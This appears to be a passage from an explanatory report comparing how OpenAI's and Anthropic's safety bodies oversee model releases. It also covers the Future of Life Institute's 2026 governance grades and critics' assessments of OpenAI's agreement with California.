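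According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Management may have respected the committee's judgement, had its own doubts about those models, or found the delays too short to contest.

The entry on staff comes from the same trial. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, indicated that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of the body whose committee can halt the company's models, although a committee can oversee safety without employing researchers, and the nonprofit may have hired people since.

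The trust's column has more gaps, which is only weak evidence that the trustees do less. They have had a say over some risk reports only since April 2026, and it isn't known whether any report has needed their approval. Nobody has questioned them in court about their work. Their choices of directors are public, but outsiders can't tell which candidates they rejected or whether they ever resisted a suggestion from Anthropic's chief executive.

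OpenAI could supply much of the information missing from its column. Its agreement with California requires it to publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the first report to explain when the SSC delayed a model, how the committee learned of safety incidents, and what staff and money it has. OpenAI had not published a report by September 2026.

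A few published numbers would help outsiders judge a board without revealing anything about a model. OpenAI could publish how many proposals the committee received, how many it changed or delayed, and the median number of days between the report and the vote. Anthropic could do the same for the risk reports that go to its trustees. Once a company has to publish such numbers, it may submit trivial proposals so that members have something to change, so an outside auditor would need to check a sample of proposals against the minutes.

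### What governance grades measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest set of grades in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition grades nine developers in six categories, including governance and accountability. In that category, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company's overall grade was higher than Anthropic's C+.

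Seven outside reviewers awarded the grades, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They used 37 indicators, four of them on governance, and relied largely on published policies, research, news reports and company disclosures. Five of the nine companies also completed a survey from the institute. Five of eight completed one for the previous edition, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025).

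The reviewers can therefore compare what companies have promised and disclosed, but they have little evidence of what happens in board meetings. A company whose board has excellent written powers could earn a B for governance even if the board approves everything and no member has read the risk report. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* also cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a company's models perform in use.

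The governance grade also covers more than safety boards. OpenAI has a part-time committee that can stop a release, while Google leaves releases to an internal forum, yet their grades are only a third of a grade apart. Either other factors must have counted heavily, or the reviewers gave OpenAI's committee little credit. The grades are also somewhat old. They came out in early July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and Paul Christiano joined its committee, and before Anthropic hired one of its trustees and published the trust agreement.

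Critics of OpenAI have produced narrower assessments, based on its agreement with California. *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that the nonprofit met the minimum requirements for control but not their intent, because only two of its 11 directors serve solely on the nonprofit's board. This criticism of the structure is fair, but it doesn't show how the other nine directors vote.

Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreement point by point and marked many of the commitments "presumed compliant". One was the SSC's contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety. "Unknown" would be more accurate there, because OpenAI has not published the contract or confirmed that the right is still in place.
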